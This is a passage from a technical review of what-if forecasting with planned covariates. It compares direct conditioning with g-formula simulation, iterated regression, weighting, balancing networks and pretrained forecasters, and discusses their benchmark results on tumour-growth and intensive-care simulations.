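The simulation overstates what the g-formula could do with such a record. Restrictions always began once infections passed the threshold, so no recorded epidemic continued past it unrestricted, and positivity fails for the plan of doing nothing. Zhang and Crawford could compute the true answer only because they had the simulator. The error from conditioning directly on the plan also occurs under less strict rules. Suppose half of all epidemics start fast and would infect 80% of people without restrictions, and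 half start slowly and would infect 10%. If governments restrict 90% of the fast ones and 10% of the slow ones, positivity holds. The true average if no epidemic were restricted is 45%, but the average among the epidemics that were not restricted is 17%.

### What different forecasters compute

A forecaster's design determines which of these quantities it learns. The table shows what four designs would return in the exercise example with unlimited data.

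| Design | First reading high, always exercise | Second reading high, always exercise | Second reading high, never exercise | Effect on the second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole plan for every step | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.40 | +0.02 |
| Reads the plan only up to each step | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.40 | +0.02 |
| Reads only the plan's value at each step | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.37 | +0.09 |
| Simulates one step at a time | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | −0.30 |

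A network that processes history and horizon together can use later plan entries when it forecasts earlier steps. If a user keeps the first session in the plan and deletes the second, the forecast probability of a high first reading drops from 0.63 to 0.10, although that reading comes before the deleted session. Anyone can test a forecaster for this by changing only the end of a plan and checking whether the beginning of the forecast changes. The test assumes that nobody anticipates the change, because customers who expect a discount on Friday may really buy less on Thursday.

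Many networks use a causal mask, so that the forecast for each step can depend only on plan entries up to that step. The forecast of the first reading is then correct, and so is the estimated effect of exercise on it, −0.20. The second forecast still conditions on both sessions but not on the first reading, so it remains at 0.42. The first forecast covers everyone who exercised at step 1, while the second covers only the 38% of them who exercised again. A forecaster whose earlier forecasts stay the same when the end of the plan changes may therefore still be wrong at every step after the first.

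TabPFN-TS treats each time step as a separate row, so its forecast for a step depends on that step's planned value and not on the rest of the plan, unless the user adds columns for earlier covariate values. In the example, a model without those columns misses the effect of the first session on the second reading and still has the bias from people's reactions.

Recursive simulation draws a first reading from a one-step model, adds it to the history, and then predicts the second. Averaging the predictions over many draws gives the g-formula estimate. Three details can make this estimate wrong.

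First, the one-step predictions must not use later plan entries. If they do, their product is the direct forecast, so drawing one step at a time makes no difference.

Second, the program has to sample values instead of feeding back the most likely one. After one session, the most likely first reading is normal, and a program that always fed back "normal" would forecast a risk of 0.10 for exercising twice.

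Third, the program has to simulate every variable that people react to and that helps predict later outcomes. Suppose the first reading comes from a finger-prick test in a separate column, and the program simulates only the glucose sensor it is meant to forecast. The second prediction then has no first reading to condition on, and the answers are again 0.42 and 0.40. The earlier shop that discounts ice cream on 95% of hot days and 5% of cool ones has the same problem, even though its manager does not react to sales. If a forecaster reads past temperatures but neither simulates nor receives future ones, its forecast will be higher for a discount planned for next week because past discounts mostly fell on hot days. It will forecast 18 extra tubs even though the discount has no effect.

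Wu and colleagues' DoFlow is an example of a full simulation. The user supplies a causal graph of all the series and a schedule of which series to set and when. Series not on the schedule evolve from the earlier values of their causes. The result depends on the graph and on the assumption that no series affects another within the same time step. In the exercise example, a session affects the reading in the same step, so the analyst would need shorter steps.

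Recursion has its own drawbacks, because errors at one step carry over to the next. Bong, Ventura and Wasserman (2026), in *Causal Inference Using Augmented Epidemic Models*, also find the null paradox from the factory example in epidemic models that contain a parameter for the effect of a policy. If an unrecorded variable such as air quality influences the outcomes over time, the fitted effect is generally nonzero even when the policy does nothing. This can happen even when sequential ignorability holds, because the variable need not influence the policy. Linear models avoid the paradox. A completely flexible model would too, but a single epidemic provides too little data to fit one.

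Two other routes avoid simulation. One is iterated regression, but its targets depend on the plan, so a new plan generally needs new regressions. The other route is to keep the single-pass forecaster and reweight its training data. Bong and colleagues recommend weights of the form

$$\prod_s \frac{p(a_s \mid H_t, a_{t+1:s-1})}{p(a_s \mid H_{s-1})},$$

which is the inverse of the fraction that separates direct conditioning from the g-formula. Among the 190 people per 1,000 who exercised twice, the 120 with a high first reading get a weight of $0.38/0.8 = 0.475$ and the 70 with a normal one get $0.38/0.2 = 1.9$. The weighted share with a high second reading is 0.25, so a single-pass forecaster trained on the weighted data returns the right answer. Like other weighting methods, it becomes unstable when the plan is rare.

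### The single pass in SSM-CGM

Isaac and colleagues describe their single pass through the network as equivalent in principle to the g-formula. The proof above shows that this holds under baseline ignorability, the condition in their equation. The exercise example shows that it can fail under sequential ignorability, the condition in their heading. The equivalence therefore depends on whether anything in the forecast hour influences the rest of the planned path.

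For heart rate, the two likely reactions to low glucose push the error in opposite directions. If low glucose speeds up the heart, glucose will have fallen first in too many of the hours with a high heart rate, so a high heart rate will seem to lower glucose more than it does. If people stop exercising when their glucose drops, too few of the full hours at a high heart rate will include such a drop, and the effect will seem smaller than it is. Both reactions require fairly low glucose, which should be uncommon in this group because few people took insulin and average glucose was 139 mg/dL. The error from heart rate alone may therefore be small, but nobody has measured it.

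The meal flags are a much clearer violation, because glucose early in the hour affects flags later in the hour. Recursive simulation would not fix this, because the flag at each step also depends on the glucose reading at that step, whereas the g-formula requires the planned covariate to come before the reading. Removing the flags from the future inputs would help more than changing the method.

The network's early forecasts would probably not shift with later plan entries. Its layers scan the series in order, and in the equations Isaac and colleagues give for them, each output depends only on inputs up to its own step. This makes the network similar to the masked design in the table, which gets the first step right but can be wrong afterwards.

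Isaac and colleagues could check how much the shortcut matters by training the same network to predict one five-minute step, running it forward twelve steps with many random draws, and comparing the result with the single pass. They would only need to simulate glucose, because the plan sets all the other time-varying inputs. The difference should be zero at the first step, and any gap that grows over the hour would point to reactions or to accumulating simulation error.

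Isaac and colleagues propose scheduled exercise as a future input. This would make the single pass easier to justify, because people book a class before they know what their glucose will be. But the record would have to contain the bookings. If it contains only the sessions people attended, and some people stay home after a low reading, the recorded exercise is again partly a reaction to glucose.

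### Channels with feedback

Information theorists met the same distinction in communication. A sender transmits symbols $x_1, x_2, \dots$ over a noisy line, and a receiver gets $y_1, y_2, \dots$. With feedback, the sender sees what arrived and chooses the next symbol accordingly. James Massey argued in 1990 that the usual measure of shared information is then misleading, because it also counts information that flows back from receiver to sender. Gerhard Kramer's notion of **causal conditioning** is the corresponding distribution, which *Directed Information* (2026) defines as

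$$p(y^n \,\|\, x^n) = \prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid y^{i-1}, x^i),$$

where $x^i$ stands for the symbols up to $i$. Replacing $x^i$ with $x^n$ inside the product gives ordinary conditioning. If the outcome is the only variable to simulate, causal conditioning is the g-formula. Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, points out that Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter had developed Pearl's interventional distributions independently, under the name of directed kernels, while studying channels with feedback.

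The theory also measures the gap. Massey's conservation law splits the total information shared by the two sequences into a part that flows forwards and a part that flows back:

$$I(X^n; Y^n) = I(X^n \to Y^n) + \sum_{i=1}^n I(Y^{i-1}; X_i \mid X^{i-1}).$$

The last sum is the information that past outcomes carry about the next covariate value. It equals the average log ratio of the direct forecast to the g-formula over the record. In the exercise example it is 0.26 bits, so the first reading accounts for about a quarter of the 0.98 bits of uncertainty about the second session given the first. That is enough to turn an effect of −0.30 into +0.016.

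*Directed Information* gives an extreme example in which $X$ is a sequence of coin flips and each $Y_i$ equals the next flip, $X_{i+1}$. As a forecasting problem, this is like a depot that sets each day's staffing to the previous day's orders. Given the whole staffing plan, a forecaster can predict all but the last day's orders exactly, but changing the staffing would not change the orders.

### Exogeneity and conditional forecasts in economics

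Economists call a variable exogenous, roughly, if it comes from outside the system under study. *Exogeneity* (Engle, Hendry and Richard, 1979), a working paper that became a standard reference after its publication in 1983, defines a variable as exogenous for a given purpose if an analyst can condition on it without losing relevant information. The paper therefore distinguishes three grades of exogeneity, depending on the purpose.

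- **Weak exogeneity** is enough for estimating a relation. The analyst can estimate how $Y$ depends on $A$ at each step without modelling how $A$ came about.
- **Strong exogeneity** is for forecasting several steps ahead given a path of $A$. It adds the requirement that past $Y$ does not help to predict $A$, which is Granger non-causality.
- **Super exogeneity** is for policy. It adds to weak exogeneity the requirement that the relation between $Y$ and $A$ stays the same when the process behind $A$ changes.

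Strong and super exogeneity each add a separate condition to weak exogeneity, and a variable can have one without the other. Exercise in the two-session example is super exogenous for the one-step relation, because a campaign that changes people's habits doesn't change the risks of 0.6 and 0.1. It is not strongly exogenous, because the first reading predicts the second session, so a what-if forecast must go one step at a time. Discounts in the ice cream example are strongly but not super exogenous when nobody records temperature. Past sales don't predict discounts, so conditioning on a path of discounts gives good forecasts as long as the shop keeps its habits. If the shop starts to choose discount days at random, the 18 extra tubs disappear. Direct conditioning answers the policy question only if a variable has both properties.

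Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon (1998), in *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, apply the three grades to policy models and connect them to the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's warning that relations estimated under one policy may change under another.

Forecasts given a path of interest rates are the closest macroeconomic counterpart to a what-if forecast with a planned covariate. In 1999 Daniel Waggoner and Tao Zha showed how to compute the full distribution of such conditional forecasts in vector autoregressions, models that predict several series from their joint past. A conditional forecast can mean two things, depending on why interest rates follow the path.

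This two-quarter example uses made-up numbers, in percentage points from normal. Growth in the first quarter is $G_1 = e$. The central bank then sets the interest rate to $R_2 = G_1 + m$, where $m$ is its departure from its usual rule. Growth in the second quarter is $G_2 = 0.8\,G_1 - 0.5\,R_2$ plus noise. The variables $e$ and $m$ are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. If we only know that the rate will be one point above normal, the best estimate of first-quarter growth rises to 0.5, since a high rate is partly a response to strong growth. The forecast for the second quarter is then $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.1$. If the bank commits to the higher rate whatever happens, first-quarter growth keeps its mean of zero, and the forecast is −0.5. The forecast of −0.1 is useful to an investor who hears a credible rumour about the rate, while a central banker choosing the rate needs the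 forecast of −0.5.

### Partial models in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Some agents plan with a learned model of what will happen after a sequence of actions. Predicting every intermediate observation, such as each frame of a video game, takes a lot of computation, so many models predict the reward directly from the starting point and the list of actions. These **partial models** condition on a plan in the same way as a single-pass forecaster.

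*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) shows the problem with a small example. An agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The plan "visit the forest, then hug" has an expected reward of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.5) = 0.25$. But an experienced agent has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies. If 95% of its hugs went to teddies, the partial model predicts $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-0.5) \approx 0.93$.

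The error changes the decision once the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Even an agent that looks at the bear before acting earns only 0.5 on average in the forest, so it should stay at home. An agent that plans with the partial model goes to the forest instead. Rezende and colleagues got the same result when they trained models on the task and used them in a standard search over possible actions.

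They also calculated what the partial model would learn from 500 randomly generated behaviours. The model became more over-optimistic as the behaviour improved. Skilled behaviour depends more on the situation, so the actions reveal more about it. A shop's record may therefore be particularly misleading to a single-pass forecaster if the shop has a good manager who discounts only when it will pay off.

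Their remedy takes less computation than simulating everything. An agent's actions depend on its observations only through its own internal calculations, so it is enough to record one quantity between observation and action, such as the action the agent intended before a random element sometimes replaced it with another. The model learns to predict this intention at each step and conditions on it along with the action. To evaluate a plan, it draws intentions from its predictions and sets the actions to those in the plan. The random element is essential because the positivity condition requires cases in which the agent did something other than what it intended.

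In a simplified Pac-Man game, with all models trained on data from the same agent, planning with the ordinary partial model gave visibly lower rewards than planning with the corrected one. In a three-dimensional maze where food appeared at random on the left or the right, the corrected model correctly generated food in about half of its simulated runs, while the ordinary model was too optimistic.

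The remedy works well for software because its designers can log every intermediate quantity. A retailer whose pricing program suggests discounts could do the same by storing each suggestion with the price the manager chose, as long as that choice depends only on the suggestion and chance. People who decide when to exercise leave no such log, so an analyst has to simulate whatever they react to.

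### Which method suits which record

An analyst usually has to judge from outside knowledge whether a record is free of feedback. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) recommends subject knowledge, the order of events and sensitivity analysis for this judgment. Where feedback is a concern, the options it lists include sequential g-computation and weighting-based marginal structural models.

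A common cause that keeps changing over the horizon can confound the forecast even if it is recorded. In the systems that Bai simulated, such a cause drives both the covariate and the outcome one step later. A forecaster that receives only the cause's past values can adjust for it at the first step. From the second step on, the planned path is informative about values of the cause that the forecaster has not seen. Supplying the future values as well closes the back-door path. These values are available in a simulation, but in practice they have to be forecast.

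| How the recorded path came about | Example | Direct conditioning | G-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised with fixed odds | A lottery picks the promotion days | Right | Right |
| Follows the calendar | A discount every Friday | Right for the usual schedule, no data on others | Right for the usual schedule, no data on others |
| Fixed in advance | A price list that the shop prints from last month's sales and never revises | Right if the model reads last month's sales | Right if the model reads last month's sales |
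| Reacts to events in the horizon | People exercise after a high reading | Usually wrong after the first step | Right if it covers everything people react to |
| Shares a changing cause with the outcome, on record | Discounts on hot days, with temperatures recorded | Wrong unless the user supplies future temperatures | Right if it includes future temperatures |
| Shares a hidden cause with the outcome | Discounts on hot days, with no temperatures recorded | Wrong | Wrong |

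## Neural networks trained to predict outcomes under a plan

Doctors change a treatment when the patient's condition changes, so medical records usually contain the feedback that makes it wrong to condition directly on the treatment plan. Since 2018, machine learning researchers have built neural networks for such records. Most of these networks estimate the mean outcome under a plan given a patient's history, and all of them rely on the assumptions of consistency, sequential ignorability and positivity. They differ in what they learn to predict, which determines how a user gets a forecast for a plan and where errors can enter.

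### Simulating every variable

G-Net, which Rui Li and colleagues published in 2021, performs recursive simulation with a recurrent network, which processes a series in order and carries a summary forward. The G-Transformer of Xiong and colleagues (2024) instead uses a transformer, which can use any earlier step directly. Both learn to predict the next value of every covariate and of the outcome from the history and the current treatment. Forecasting under a new plan, or under a rule that sets each treatment from the simulated history, requires new simulated paths but no retraining.

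Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *IGC-Net for Conditional Average Potential Outcome Estimation over Time*, argue that this approach is inefficient. With 25 vital signs and one outcome, a plan of six steps requires the joint distribution of $5 \times 26 = 130$ future values, and an error in any of them can carry over into the forecast. This objection is fair if the user wants only a mean, but weaker if the user wants the chance of at least one dangerous reading during the plan, which depends on the joint distribution.

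### Regressing backwards through the plan

Hess and colleagues' own network, IGC-Net, performs iterated regression. One part of it summarises the history, and a separate output, called a head, handles each step of the plan. Training alternates between two operations:

- **Generation.** For each recorded history, the program fills in the planned treatments and uses the current network to predict the final outcome from each intermediate step. It then treats these predictions as fixed numbers.
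- **Learning.** The program adjusts each head to predict the number generated for the following step. The last head has no later step, so it learns from the recorded final outcome.

The generated numbers are inaccurate at first. The last head improves first because it is trained on real outcomes. This provides better targets for the head before it, and so on back to the first step.

In the earlier exercise example, the last head learns the risks after a second session, 0.6 and 0.1. The generation step assigns one of these risks to each of the 500 people in 1,000 who exercised at step 1, whether or not they exercised again. The first head learns the average of the assigned risks, the correct 0.25. Direct conditioning and weighting use only the 190 people who exercised twice.

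IGC-Net makes a forecast by giving its first head the history and the first planned treatment. The training targets already include the rest of the plan, so IGC-Net, like other iterated regressions, generally needs retraining for a new plan. It also returns only a mean.

Iterated regression can also go wrong when its models shrink the effect of treatment, as Poulos found in simulations of 10,000 psychiatric patients who each took one of six antipsychotic drugs. One rule switched patients to another drug after warning signs such as an emergency visit. In one simulated dataset, the true risk of diabetes by month 36 under this rule was 6.8%. Iterated regression gave 6.5% with logistic regressions but 12.2% with an ensemble of standard machine learning methods. The ensemble shrank the predicted effect of each month's drug to 71% of its size in the logistic regressions. Because only about a fifth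 of patients were already taking the drug that the rule prescribed, this shrinkage affected most patients at each of 37 backward steps and pulled the estimate towards the risk under usual treatment. Recurrent networks avoided this error under the switching rule, but they increasingly underestimated the risk under a rule that switched drugs at random.

### Weighting by the probability of treatment

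Recurrent marginal structural networks (2018), from Bryan Lim, Ahmed Alaa and Mihaela van der Schaar, use inverse probability weights. Some networks estimate the probability of each recorded treatment given the history, and others learn to predict outcomes from the weighted cases. Forecasting outcomes under a new plan requires only another pass through the trained outcome networks.

Like other weighting methods, this one is weakest on long plans. In Poulos' simulations, only 3% to 4% of uncensored patients were still following the fixed plan or the switching rule at month 36. The ensemble estimated the probability of following that long at below 0.025 for more than 90% of them, which gives each a weight above 40. Recurrent networks did so for only 38% under the fixed plan and 27% under the switching rule, so the weights depended heavily on the model that estimated them. Even under the random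 rule, where every patient had a reasonable chance of following the plan, 95% intervals from weighting with the ensemble contained the true risk at month 36 only 43% of the time, because small errors in the monthly probabilities had multiplied over three years.

### Combining regression and weighting

Doubly robust methods start from an iterated regression and use weights to correct it. For two steps, Frauen and colleagues' version gives each person the value

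$$\hat Y = Q_1 + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_1 = a_1\}}{\pi_1}(Q_2 - Q_1) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_1 = a_1, A_2 = a_2\}}{\pi_1 \pi_2}(Y_2 - Q_2),$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the regression predictions and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities of the planned treatments given the history. If the regressions are exact, the two corrections average to zero. If the probabilities are exact, the corrections remove the regressions' errors. A second network then predicts $\hat Y$ from the history at the forecast date.

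The values can be extreme. In the exercise example, the value for someone who exercised twice, with a normal first reading and a high second one, is $0.25 + 2 \times (0.1 - 0.25) + 10 \times (1 - 0.1) = 8.95$, although the outcome can only be 0 or 1. Frauen and colleagues therefore give less weight in the second regression to histories for which they expect $\hat Y$ to vary most.

The comparison used simulated data with time-varying confounding and some very unlikely treatments. All the methods, including history adjustment (direct conditioning), used the same transformer design. The table shows the root mean squared error of the estimated effect, multiplied by ten and averaged over five runs.

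| Method | 1 treatment | 2 treatments | 3 treatments | 5 treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History adjustment | 1.6 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Iterated regression | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Weighting | 0.6 | 1.4 | 14.8 | 5.0 |
| Doubly robust | 0.7 | 1.4 | 14.6 | 5.7 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

History adjustment performs as well as iterated regression with one treatment but several times worse with two, as the theory predicts. With three treatments, weighting is as inaccurate as history adjustment, even though weighting has no bias with unlimited data.

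Poulos used recurrent networks in a doubly robust estimator of population averages, which cannot give a forecast for one patient. With the networks, the estimator had the same average error as with the ensemble (0.0064) and ran in 25 minutes instead of 56. Its 95% intervals were too narrow, containing the true risk only 82% to 87% of the time at month 36 under the two rules that can change a patient's drug. Poulos suggests that fitting and evaluating the networks on the same patients made the residuals too small.

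### Adding up the effects of single steps

A user who wants to compare two plans needs only the difference between them. Ma, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2025), in *DeepBlip*, estimate it as a sum of one-step effects, which statisticians call blips:

$$E[Y_{t+h}(a) - Y_{t+h}(a') \mid H_t] = \sum_{s=t+1}^{t+h} \psi_s(H_t)\,(a_s - a'_s).$$

A first network predicts the final outcome and the treatments from the history at each step. Subtracting these predictions from the recorded values leaves the variation the history does not explain. Under sequential ignorability, the leftover variation in treatment is as good as random. A second network learns the coefficients $\psi_s$ by relating the leftover outcome to the leftover treatments. Earlier methods solved for the coefficients one at a time, from the last step to the first, which would require a separate network for each step. DeepBlip learns them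 together by running the second network twice in each training round and holding one set of predictions fixed.

Once a user has the coefficients, computing the effect of any plan takes only a sum. In the exercise example, the coefficients are −0.10 for the first session and −0.20 for the second, and they give the correct effect for all four plans. They would not do so if the second session helped only after a high first reading. The second session would then lower the risk by 0.10 on its own but by 0.06 after a first session, because the first session makes high readings rarer, so no single coefficient would fit both cases. Ma and colleagues suggest replacing the treatment with a nonlinear function of it. As they write it, this function covers one step at a time, so it could capture a curved response to a dose but not this dependence between steps. DeepBlip also does not forecast the outcome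 itself.

### The dispute over balancing

The Counterfactual Recurrent Network (Bica and colleagues, 2020) and the Causal Transformer (Melnychuk and colleagues, 2022) instead use an encoder to compress the history into a list of numbers, called a representation. A second network learns to predict the next treatment from the representation, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail and still forecast the outcome well. If this succeeds, the representation has the same distribution whichever treatment follows, as a patient's history would in a randomised trial. *CAETC* (Nguyen, Robles-Granda and Varshney, 2026) describes the aim as breaking the association between the history and the planned treatment.

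Hess and colleagues object that both networks estimate the direct conditional mean, which leaves an error that no amount of data removes. They point out that balancing came from work on one-time treatments, where it was meant to reduce variance in small samples, and that it may add bias. They call using such networks in medicine "irresponsible". Frauen and colleagues also classify both networks as history adjustment.

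The exercise example shows how balancing can add bias. After the first session, people with a high reading are more likely to exercise again, so a representation that keeps the reading helps predict the second session. Perfect balance therefore requires the network to discard the reading. For people who exercised at step 1, it would then forecast a risk of 0.42 with a second session and 0.35 without one. The second session would seem harmful, although it lowers the risk by 0.20. A network that kept the reading would get this one-step forecast right.

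Nguyen and colleagues accept part of the criticism, citing an empirical study by Huang and colleagues (2024) which found that adversarial training, the contest between the two networks, loses information about the covariates. Their method, CAETC, still balances the representation but also trains the network to reconstruct the latest treatment, outcome and covariates from it.

They also prove an error bound for a single yes-or-no treatment. The total error, over both the treatment people received and the one they did not, is at most the error on recorded treated and untreated cases plus a term that grows with the divergence between the two groups' representations. The proof requires an invertible representation, meaning that the whole history can be recovered from it. Such a representation only relabels the histories, so the two groups remain exactly as different as before. Balancing can shrink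 the divergence term only by losing information, and then the bound no longer applies. The bound also covers only one step, where a regression on the full history has no confounding bias to remove. It therefore gives no reason to think that balancing corrects time-varying confounding.

Hess and colleagues' description does not fit CAETC exactly, because CAETC forecasts one step at a time and feeds each predicted outcome back in as if it were a recorded one. This is close to the g-formula when treatment depends only on past outcomes. The bias can return if treatment also depends on vital signs, because CAETC replaces all vital signs after the forecast date with a marker for missing data.

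In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on simulated outcomes for intensive-care patients, the older balancing networks had larger errors than a plain recurrent network without balancing. Over plans of one to ten steps, the average error was 0.554 for the plain network, 0.578 for the Counterfactual Recurrent Network and 0.684 for the Causal Transformer, although the transformer was better than the plain network for the first two steps. CAETC had 0.535. In a test on simulated tumours, removing balancing from a version of CAETC raised the error from 8.89 to 9.43, but the errors varied by about 1 or more between runs, so the evidence that balancing helped is weak.

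### The tumour-growth benchmark

Most of these papers test their networks on the same simulator of lung cancer, which researchers adapted from a 2017 medical model. A tumour grows more slowly as it approaches its maximum size, and chemotherapy and radiotherapy shrink it. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues print, the probability of each treatment on a given day is

$$\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{13}\,(\bar D - 6.5)\right),$$

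where $\bar D$ is the tumour's average diameter in centimetres over the last 15 days and $\gamma$ sets the strength of confounding. At $\gamma = 0$, treatment is a coin flip. At $\gamma = 10$, a patient whose tumour has averaged 2 cm has a 3% chance of each treatment, and one whose tumour has averaged 11 cm has a 97% chance. At $\gamma = 20$, the chances are 0.1% and 99.9%.

Hess and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 10 to 20 and measured the error for plans of two treatments.

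| Network | How it uses the record | $\gamma = 10$ | $\gamma = 15$ | $\gamma = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGC-Net | iterated regression | 3.13 | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Recurrent marginal structural network | weighting | 3.34 | 4.22 | 4.62 |
| Causal Transformer | balancing | 3.44 | 3.87 | 4.49 |
| G-Net | simulation | 3.51 | 3.94 | 4.24 |
| Counterfactual Recurrent Network | balancing | 4.05 | 4.84 | 4.80 |
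| G-Transformer (Xiong) | simulation | 5.42 | 5.81 | 6.00 |

The Causal Transformer's error rose by 31%, compared with 19% for IGC-Net and 21% for G-Net. This pattern would be expected if balancing leaves some confounding in place, but the differences between methods are often no larger than the variation between training runs. Weighting doesn't have this bias, yet its error grew fastest. Raising $\gamma$ both strengthens the confounding and makes some treatments very rare, so the benchmark cannot separate the two problems. Hess and colleagues also tested overlap by multiplying the log-odds of treatment by a factor. $\gamma$ does the same thing in the formula above, so this test largely repeats the first one over a wider range.

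Ma and colleagues compared plans of three treatments on the same simulator. DeepBlip had the lowest error at every $\gamma$ from 2 upwards, and its lead was largest above 6.

The simulator guarantees consistency, because the program applies treatments in the same way whether it assigns them by the usual rule or by the plan. It also guarantees sequential ignorability, because treatment depends only on the recorded size of the tumour. A low error therefore means that a network can approximate the g-formula from a limited sample, but it is not evidence that a hospital's record contains everything the doctors reacted to.

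Hess and colleagues tried to relax this by adding a hidden trait to each patient. One standard deviation of the trait raised the odds of treatment by 22% and changed the tumour's daily growth by up to 2 percentage points. The error of IGC-Net rose from 3.41 to 3.61, and they call IGC-Net "fairly robust". But the trait had little influence on treatment, and because it never changed, a network could partly infer it from the tumour's past growth. A hidden cause that appears after the forecast date would be a harder test.

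### The intensive-care benchmark

The second common benchmark starts from MIMIC-III, a database of real intensive-care patients. Researchers use 25 recorded measurements, such as heart rate and haemoglobin, to compute how a simulated outcome would develop without treatment. They then add the effects of simulated treatments, so they know the true outcome under any plan. Because these treatments never change the recorded measurements, only the simulated outcome can both respond to earlier treatment and influence later treatment.

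Hess and colleagues varied the number of training patients and the length of the plan:

| Network | 1,000 patients, 2 steps | 1,000 patients, 6 steps | 3,000 patients, 2 steps | 3,000 patients, 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGC-Net | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Causal Transformer | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual Recurrent Network | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| G-Transformer (Xiong) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
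| G-Net | 0.56 | 1.03 | 0.54 | 1.11 |
| Recurrent marginal structural network | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

Both balancing networks beat the simulation and weighting networks in every column, even though Hess and colleagues regard the balancing networks as biased. Their explanation is that these networks need only a regression, whereas simulation has to model 25 measurements at each future step and weighting has to divide by small probabilities.

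A calculation with invented numbers shows when bias is worth accepting. Suppose direct conditioning has a bias of 2 mmHg at any sample size and a variance of $2{,}000/n$ for $n$ patients, while an unbiased weighting method has a variance of $10{,}000/n$. Their mean squared errors are $4 + 2{,}000/n$ and $10{,}000/n$, so direct conditioning is more accurate with fewer than 2,000 patients. Stronger feedback lowers this threshold by increasing the bias, while more covariates tend to raise it by making the unbiased method noisier.

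An error that stays flat as the number of patients grows is not enough to show that a method is biased. The Causal Transformer's error at six steps hardly changed between 1,000 and 3,000 patients, as it would with an irreducible bias. But G-Net's error did not fall either, and G-Net has no such bias in principle.

Ma and colleagues used the same kind of data for longer plans and measured the error in the estimated difference in outcome between two plans. For four treatments, DeepBlip had an error of 0.50, IGC-Net 0.52 and the Causal Transformer 0.64. For eleven, the errors were 0.98, 1.50 and 1.98. (Their table lists IGC-Net as GT, because an earlier version of Hess and colleagues' paper called it G-transformer. Xiong and colleagues' simulator has the same name.) G-Net was better than the Causal Transformer for short plans but had a larger error, 3.12, for eleven treatments, as expected if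 simulation errors accumulate. The benchmark may suit DeepBlip, because its simulator adds treatment effects to an untreated course, and DeepBlip also adds up effects.

Forecasts can be tested against the real outcomes in MIMIC-III only for the treatments that patients received. Hess and colleagues call this a sanity check. With 1,000 patients and six steps, the error in forecasting blood pressure was 10.9 for IGC-Net, 11.0 for the Causal Transformer and 15.0 for G-Net. Frauen and colleagues tested forecasts for patients who were on a ventilator at every step. For four steps, history adjustment did about as well as iterated regression (errors of 0.79 and 0.78 standard deviations), and the stabilised doubly robust method did best (0.71). They suspect that iterated regression is noisier because it fits several models. Any backtest on people who happened to follow the plan, including this one,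 also favours history adjustment.

### Networks trained only on synthetic patients

All the networks above need training on each new dataset. CausalLongPFN (Zare and colleagues, June 2026) avoids this because it is a prior-fitted network, which trains once on many artificial datasets and then takes a new dataset as input. It has 8.1 million parameters and trained on 2.56 million tasks, each from a randomly generated causal system in which treatment depends on the patient's changing state. Each task contains the records of 3 to 500 artificial patients, plus one more patient whose next outcome the network must predict. In some tasks the correct answer is the outcome under an imposed plan. These tasks train the network directly to predict the results of interventions from confounded records, which ordinary forecasting data cannot do.

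A user gives the network the records of similar patients, one patient's history and a plan, and the network's parameters stay fixed. For a longer plan, the network predicts one step, adds the predicted mean to the history and repeats. Feeding back only the mean can bias the forecast, as in the exercise example. Zare and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation and suggest drawing random values instead. The current version accepts only four distinct treatments, so it could not take a continuous price or dose.

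Zare and colleagues compared CausalLongPFN with six methods that trained separately on 40 to 500 patients from each system. Averaged over simulated cancer, HIV and warfarin (a blood thinner) and real intensive-care records, its error one step ahead was 0.222, against 0.223 for the best competitor, a marginal structural model (the classical form of weighting). Five steps ahead, its error was 0.389, the third lowest after recurrent marginal structural networks (0.350) and G-Net (0.379). The intensive-care records test only outcomes under the treatments that patients received. On the three simulated systems alone, the five-step error was 0.29 for both CausalLongPFN and the marginal structural model, and 0.22 for recurrent marginal structural networks. CausalLongPFN's 90% intervals one step ahead were too narrow and contained 85% of outcomes.

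The ranking of the older networks changes from study to study. For plans of five treatments, G-Net's error was 1.7 times the Causal Transformer's in Hess and colleagues' intensive-care test with 1,000 patients. It was slightly lower than the Causal Transformer's in Ma and colleagues' version, and less than half the Causal Transformer's in Zare and colleagues' average. The studies differ in sample size, in how they generate treatments and in how they tune the competitors. Hess, Ma and Nguyen each report that their own method came first on the simulated benchmarks. Someone choosing a network for a particular record would learn more from a simulation with that record's sample size, plan length and strength of feedback than from these comparisons.

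## What pretrained forecasters answer when asked what-if

The networks in the previous section learn from many patients and are built to estimate the outcome under a plan. A pretrained forecaster gets one series and a plan, and it was trained only to predict accurately. In October 2026, Bai used simulated systems with known true effects to measure how much of such a forecaster's what-if answer is an effect and how much is an association.

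### A control, an outcome and a common cause

Bai's system has a control $A$, an outcome $Y$ and a common cause $Z$, which has its own letter because the forecaster does not always see it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Z_t &= 0.6\,Z_{t-1} + \text{noise} \\
A_t &= 0.5\,A_{t-1} + \alpha Z_{t-1} + \text{noise} \\
Y_t &= 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + \beta A_t + \gamma Z_{t-1} + \text{noise}
\end{aligned}
$$

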